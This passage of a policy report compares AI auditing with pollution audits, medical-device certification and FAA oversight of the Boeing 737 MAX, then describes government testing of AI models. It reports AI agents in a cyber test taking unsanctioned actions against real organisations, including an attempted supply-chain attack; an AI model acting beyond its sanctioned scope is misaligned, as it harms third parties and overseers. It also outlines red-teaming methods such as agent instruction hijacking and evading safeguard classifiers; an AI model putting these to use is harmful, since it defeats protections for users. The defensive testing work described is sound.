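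Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, by charging more where they knew less. His proposal would also give the insurer a right to inspect the developer, which might fix the problem CSIS describes. But he concedes that insurance fails for the worst disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay a claim that large. An insurer has no reason to charge more for the risk of a disaster larger than one that would already bankrupt it.

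Weil wants other tools for those risks, including public oversight, a duty on insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and perhaps shared liability. Under shared liability, every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused. American nuclear operators already have an arrangement like this. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That is probably true of many precautions, but an insurer has no financial reason to require one that prevents only catastrophes.

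### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should hire the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants.

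The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither choose the auditor nor withhold the money. Independent engineers then repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of about a fifth of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched these repeat measurements.

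Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

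Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old one (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from each other). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This makes sense, because the regulator was most likely to punish extreme violations once they were honestly reported. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits.

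The experiment strongly supports Weil's claim that auditors go easy on the firms that hire them. It also suggests a remedy he doesn't discuss, which is to keep private auditors but stop firms from choosing them. Because the researchers changed several things at once, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fees or the back-checks.

AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer with a probe in a chimney can show that an auditor's number was wrong. If an IVO reported that a model was unlikely to help terrorists, a second team might disagree, but it would be hard to prove that the first had been dishonest. Back-checks would therefore work well only for results that someone else can reproduce. Changing who hires the auditor should still help, since an IVO has the same reason to please a paying client.

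### The French breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required it to get approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that a national government has authorised to check products such as medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German company, which approved its implants from 1997.

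TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and audited its quality management system. PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the business records, which would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants.

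PIP went bankrupt, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud. Many of the women therefore sued the certifier. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw signs that a device might break the rules. National law would decide whether it owed patients compensation, and the German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts reached conflicting decisions for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to victims.

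PIP also had liability insurance, as French law required. The policy, from Allianz, covered only harm that occurred in France, and in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not forbid this limit. Allianz had money at stake but did not prevent the fraud. The case illustrates Weil's claim that insurance improves safety only if the cover is adequate.

It is less clear that the way PIP paid its certifier caused the failure. PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, and a randomly assigned auditor might also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and tested no implants. But a certifier competing for customers has little reason to offer surprise inspections that the law doesn't require.

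The EU has changed its rules for the certifiers of medical devices, known as notified bodies, but manufacturers still choose and pay them. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least every third year. A regulation that has applied since May 2021 requires an unannounced visit at least every five years, with tests on samples of the product. Experts from the Commission and other countries now help to assess notified bodies before they are authorised. A manufacturer must also tell a new notified body if another one has refused its application, which makes it harder to shop around.

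### Choosing, paying, re-checking and revoking

Gujarat's results support having a public body choose the certifier, at random or by rotation, from a list of qualified organisations. This is difficult in a voluntary scheme like Connecticut's, because a developer assigned a strict IVO could withdraw. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, as the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be, so the Illinois legislature could have the state assign auditors without regulating how developers build models. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some would have to be excluded because they also work for it, so there might often be only two or three to choose from.

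Developers can still bear the cost if they pay a levy into a pool and the pool pays a fee that doesn't depend on the result. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use a game theory model to show how trying to make auditors strict by paying them mainly for the problems they find can backfire. Companies learn to behave well when audits are good, so auditors find little, earn little and stop investing in better methods. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time unless there is evidence that they missed something they should have caught. The back-checks in Gujarat provided that kind of evidence.

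CAISI could check an IVO's work by repeating a random sample of its tests, using the same version of the model and the same level of access. Developers would have to keep that version available. Where an IVO's finding was a judgement, a second team could at least review the records behind it. The French regulator caught PIP because surgeons told it about ruptures, so whoever re-checks AI certificates should also receive incident reports and compare them with the certificates.

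Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner can suspend or remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, if it isn't independent, or if a model it certified causes the harm that certification was meant to prevent and this exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. These powers are broad but would be awkward to use, because there are at most five IVOs and each may have clients that rely on its certificates. TÜV Rheinland is still a notified body for medical devices. A public body that also assigned the work could send a careless certifier fewer clients, a milder penalty that it could use more often.

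## What happened when aviation regulators let manufacturers certify their own work?

The auditors in Gujarat and PIP's certifier were outsiders paid by the firms they inspected. In American aviation, the person who certifies part of an aircraft is often an employee of the company that built it, acting on the government's behalf. Nobody can sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets binding airworthiness rules. But the FAA relies on industry to show that the design meets those rules, and it accepts an industry document as a way to prove that flight software is safe.

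### An industry standard for flight software

RTCA, a non-profit body that brings companies and officials together, published the document, DO-178C, in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the law, so a manufacturer can propose another method. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European equivalent, the alternative must give the same level of software safety and the regulator must approve it. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow all the parts that apply.

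The manufacturer first works out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome sets the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to some of the people on board | 69 |
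| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of flight plan | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

One level A objective requires the developer to show, for each decision in the code, that every condition can change the result on its own. Suppose a program warns the pilots if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. The developer needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the gear condition true, and one with only the altitude condition true. Only the first should produce the warning.

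Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A the developer must also trace each system requirement to software requirements, then to code and tests, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. An inspector who finds code with no requirement behind it will record a problem even if the code works perfectly. Somebody other than the person who produced the evidence must be able to review it, and the FAA can ask for any of it.

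A company that modifies approved software must also analyse what the change could affect and repeat the checks that the analysis calls for. Before reusing old software, it must review the software's service history and fix known safety problems. Software that the FAA approved at level C can't move into a level A system without an upgrade.

### Why regulators look at the process

All this paperwork exists because testing can't show that software is safe enough. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, set out the classic proof in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that receives K inputs an hour and has the same probability p of failing on each. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

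1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

Suppose the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Flight control software may receive 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 over the flight, so p can be no higher than about 3 in a million billion. Such a program would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester who ran one copy continuously would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and one who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Even then, a single failure would be weak statistical evidence. (The 3/n rule for safety certificates leads to the same difficulty.)

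Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the testing time needed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

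The other approach is redundancy. If two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because both teams can misread the same unclear requirement or overlook the same rare situation. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates.

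There are exceptions. A program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second would take only 16 days to test to the same standard. Ashmore (2014), of a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that in such cases a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a reasonable criticism of DO-178C, though it doesn't help with flight controls.

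According to Levy and Perl, investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control code seems to have followed its detailed specification, but the specification was dangerous. DO-178C can show that code matches its requirements, but it relies on earlier work to get the requirements and the severity level right. Boeing's staff did much of that earlier work.

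### Employees who act for the regulator

Federal law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private persons. Most aviation authorities do something similar because it gives them access to more experts. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a company run a unit of its own employees who make findings for the regulator.

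Suppose Boeing has to show that a brake controller complies with a rule. Its engineers write an analysis, and an authorised representative, also employed by Boeing, reviews it and decides whether it satisfies the FAA's requirements. The FAA can accept this decision without redoing the work. It chooses which decisions to make itself, and one of its offices supervises Boeing's unit of representatives.

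In principle, delegation lets FAA engineers spend their time on whatever is new or dangerous. But the representatives' pay and careers depend on a company that wants its aircraft certified quickly, and the FAA needs to know enough about a design to recognise which parts are new or dangerous. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX, including the plans that covered the new flight-control software, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

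### What the FAA didn't learn about MCAS

The MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines sat differently on the wing, which affected how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

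Most of this table comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The detail about the FAA's flight-test staff comes from the Transportation Department's Inspector General, as Courthouse News reported.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA knew |
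|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Four authorised representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | A representative agreed to the plan; the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
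| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed | Flight-test staff knew, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not |
| The same day | Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed; the officials responsible didn't know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, and colleagues discounted them | The representative didn't pass the concerns on |

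Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react to such a problem within four seconds, so the simulator result mattered a great deal, but Boeing had no legal duty to report it. The committee also acknowledged that the representatives broke no FAA rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

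Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA. It did not redo its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, so part of its paperwork described a less powerful version of MCAS than the one it sold.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another bad reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis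 Ababa with 157 people on board. The two crashes killed all 346 passengers and crew.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling an uncontrolled stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The ban lasted 20 months. Before lifting it, the FAA made Boeing change MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

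### What the inquiries concluded

The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification alongside its own staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, and some had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. The reviewers thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. They also found that the FAA had followed its rule for updated aircraft, but that the rule didn't require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted.

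House Democrats blamed "regulatory capture" and concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. They also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with the company. Republicans on the committee, in a 2020 statement published by AJOT, stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed review. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary also defended delegation in January 2020.

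The Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. An aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe if the rules don't account for how its systems will interact.

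The evidence conflicts on whether Boeing put pressure on its representatives. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Inspector General found evidence of such pressure at the time, but none directly related to the MAX. The international reviewers, however, heard reports of pressure on people certifying the MAX.

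Even if the FAA had done all the certification work itself, its engineers would still have relied on Boeing to describe MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff also failed to tell their own colleagues about the redesign. But a better-staffed FAA that kept control of the new flight-control software would have had a good chance of asking why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The clearest fault in the delegation system was that several people whose job was to represent the FAA knew about problems and didn't tell the agency.

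### The 2020 law and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still let manufacturers certify their own work but gave the FAA more control over the process. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can also impose larger fines on companies that pressure unit members.

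The early evidence on enforcement is mixed. In February 2021 Boeing had to pay $5.4 million for missing targets in a 2015 settlement, and agreed to pay about $1.2 million more over two cases that included undue pressure. These are small sums for Boeing, and both matters began before the new law. Senate Commerce Committee staff had also found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, during the process meant to fix the aircraft.

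The law also required an independent review of how manufacturers run their certification units. The reviewers reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against unit members, but that retaliation was still possible, for instance through decisions about their pay. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on how the FAA certifies changes to existing aircraft, which was central to the MAX case.

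In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The Inspector General later judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective", as Flying's *DOT Audit* reported. The accident suggests that the FAA's difficulty in supervising Boeing went beyond one piece of software, though it isn't a direct test of the 2020 law's reforms, because it was a manufacturing fault and the law mostly concerns design.

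The FAA has changed how much certification work it delegates as it has learned more. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it gave some of this work back, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can check Boeing's work by comparing it with that of its own inspectors.

### Confidential reports and a safety team

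Aviation also has programmes that depend more on cooperation than inspection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which is not a regulator, took it over in 1976.

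A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a hazard can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove anything that could identify the person. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put the anonymous version in a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and someone who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it in another way. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

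The reports can reveal hazards, such as two airports with confusingly similar charts. They can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them and some do so mainly for the protection.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), formed in the late 1990s, brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its first goal was to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% in ten years. Its members studied past accidents, estimated which measures would prevent the most deaths, and agreed to adopt them. According to the FAA, that risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team then aimed to halve the remaining risk by 2025.

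### How much credit do these programmes deserve?

The FAA attributes the 83% to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Their effects are hard to separate. One of the team's first measures was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which the FAA made compulsory in 2000. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft and training pilots in better simulators. The starting point included two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people, so the following decade would probably have looked better even without any programme. Fatal accident rates also fell in other countries.

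No one ran a trial in which some airlines joined and others didn't, so we have nothing like the Gujarat experiment to settle the matter. The programmes probably helped, since airlines learned about hazards they would otherwise have discovered only from a crash. But I put more weight on the individual hazards the programmes identified than on the 83%.

By 2019, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years, but nobody had acted on the pattern in time.

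### What carries over to AI?

Airlines cooperate partly because a crash on one airline frightens passengers on all of them. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants for similar reasons. AI developers share some of this interest, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But a developer can also gain customers by releasing a riskier model sooner, and Weil argues that those customers have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. A detailed report on how an AI safeguard failed could also help attackers, whereas a pilot's account of a confusing runway sign is harmless to publish.

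A confidential channel could still be useful for AI. Staff at AI companies could use it to report near misses, such as a test that almost let a model reach the internet, to a body that can't punish them. NIST would be a natural host in the United States because it isn't a regulator. NIST would have to keep some reports secret and share them only with developers who needed the warning. The government would also need to protect the people who reported.

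The FAA's experience also shows that a government needs many experts. CAISI and UK AISI have made a good start, but neither has anything like the FAA's legal powers or its decades of experience with one type of product. If a government let developers' own employees certify models, it should still have its own testers evaluate new and dangerous capabilities. The international reviewers also recommended that Boeing's representatives be able to speak openly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. An equivalent rule for AI would be easy to adopt, and could also require representatives to report concerns that their company had dismissed.

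DO-178C doesn't suit trained models, because training sets a model's billions of weights from data and nobody can trace a given weight back to a requirement. Zietsman, who is promoting a framework of his own, quotes European aviation researchers who concluded that in machine learning the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, has been drafting a standard for AI in aircraft, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. It would replace some of the tracing with records of the training data, statistical limits on errors, and a precise description of the conditions in which the system will operate. That description is feasible for a camera that looks for runways but much harder for a general chatbot.

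The broader principle may transfer better to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), three safety specialists at the University of York point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They object that the arguments AI researchers have sketched for the safety of frontier models concentrate on tests of the finished model. A government could ask developers for evidence from earlier stages, such as what they removed from the training data and why, without telling them what to remove.

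The FAA's power to ground a fleet also backs up its softer tools. After the 2019 grounding order, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could carry passengers again. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but US federal agencies have no comparable standing power over frontier models. Withdrawing a model that ran only on the developer's servers would be easier than grounding aircraft, because the company could switch it off in minutes. If the developer had published the weights, a withdrawal order would do little about the copies people had already downloaded.

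## What happens when a government tests models with the developer's consent?

CAISI tests the models that developers agree to hand over, and the developers decide what to do about the findings. It has no power like the FAA's to ground an aircraft. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. Both companies promised access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

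On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements to let the US government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major US frontier labs, but this leaves out Meta, which signed the White House accord in September. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI on the same day. UK AISI began testing models before release in early 2024 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

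CAISI reported in May that it had done more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't show how many tests each company agreed to, or how many led a developer to change or delay a model.

### What do developers hand over?

CAISI mainly tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. If a tester asks a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal worked once, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. The tester can find out by testing a version with its refusals removed. If that version answers correctly, public safety depends on the public version's safeguards, and the tester can go on to try to get past them.

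OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work in September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The table lists what the two companies provided between them, though neither gave everything in it to both governments.

| What testers received | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
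| Versions of the model without some or all of its safeguards | Measure what the model can do, and judge how harmful its answers are |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Find weaknesses before the public could |
| Scores from the filters, or the written reasoning of the monitoring models | See how close an attack came to working, and improve it |
| Internal rules on prohibited content, and notes on known weaknesses | Aim at likely gaps instead of searching blindly |
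| Accounts that the company wouldn't ban | Keep attacking after setting off alarms |

Criminals don't get this help, so a flaw that took testers a week to find might take them much longer. An attack's success in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often it would work in public, but finding the flaw this way does let the developer fix it first.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A weapons expert checking a model's answer may need to compare it with secret information, which they can't do in an ordinary office. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

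The public has no right to see the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for transparency about testing. The two governments still chose to publish some results, including those from their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

### Which flaws did developers fix?

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of its ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

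CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were harmless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block any use of them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks an agent's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Finding this attack took knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI models. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, UK AISI's testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the testers could still find a method that beat the whole system, but developing it took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before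 the method was ready.

Anthropic gave both governments early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", automated filters that block harmful requests and answers. The testers found several ways to disguise a request so that the filters missed it. After one of these discoveries, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, and a developer that ignored a finding would probably not announce it. NIST has endorsed them as examples of concrete security improvements that followed CAISI's tests. The accounts are good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws and that developers sometimes fix them quickly, but they are not enough to judge how often this happens.

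Some safeguards need knowledge that a company can't easily get. Much of what governments know about designing nuclear weapons is secret, so a developer may struggle to tell a dangerous question from a physics student's homework. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to build a classifier that spots queries about nuclear weapons. The agency could judge which questions pointed to weapons work without Anthropic having to learn the secrets. This seems to be one of the better arguments for government involvement, because a private auditor would have had the same trouble as Anthropic. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the classifier works.

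### Britain's hardest simulated network

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest of them.

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no password for the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research computers. UK AISI didn't deliberately include a way to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical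 successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so customers would not get the same performance. No security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows's standard protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the company and skip a step the designers had meant to be hard. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and the models had to complete only one narrow task.

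The older and newer models faced the same network under the same conditions, so the gap between them is still hard to dismiss. The absolute result deserves more caution. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company.

Haigh still used the result to press organisations to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can monitor. Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new, but a hospital IT manager who has asked for money to replace an old server can now cite a government test. A published result can be useful in this way even if the developer changes nothing.

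### When the test is the danger

Testing a model that can break into networks is itself risky. During a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, UK AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions and said it knew of no real-world harm.

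UK AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. It also ran simulations to see whether newer models would behave similarly, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The incident produced useful research, but it was an embarrassing accident for a safety institute. Any government that tests unreleased models must pay for secure facilities and staff who can watch the models closely.

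### Executive Order 14409

In early May 2026, news reports suggested that the White House was considering compulsory reviews of new models, largely because of Mythos. The order President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the reviews voluntary. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create two things.

One classified process measures how good a model is at cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Its director must first consult other officials, including the national cyber director.

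The other is a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose a company is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The steps would be:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is covered, and NSA decides.
2. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections for the company's secrets.
3. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as banks or electricity companies, that will get the model early.
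4. The partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar.
5. The company releases the model to everyone else, whenever it chooses.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. A month is probably enough to run a test like Zero Energy many times, but it is short compared with the roughly three months that UK AISI and OpenAI spent on biological safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to find some risks, and that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

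The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This reassured companies that feared compulsory approval, but the clause limits only section 3. The government kept its other powers, and ten days later it used one against Anthropic.

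### A framework that the public can't read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time, but gave no details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House planned to brief companies on 4 August, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details.

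More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published its framework for testing AI models. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that there was no requirement to release test results or name the companies that took part, although OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

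Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a list of the most worrying cyber skills might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the scheme's rules, such as how a company applies, how long a review takes and who can see its model. A small developer needs to know these rules to decide sensibly whether to volunteer. Leaving out open-source developers is a particular mistake because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so a review before release is the government's best chance to prevent harm.

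### Who checks NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the process can check either decision. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models reach trusted partners without review, and one set too low would delay companies by up to a month for no reason. The federation also notes that no public criteria exist for choosing the trusted partners, which will get early access to some of the world's most powerful models.

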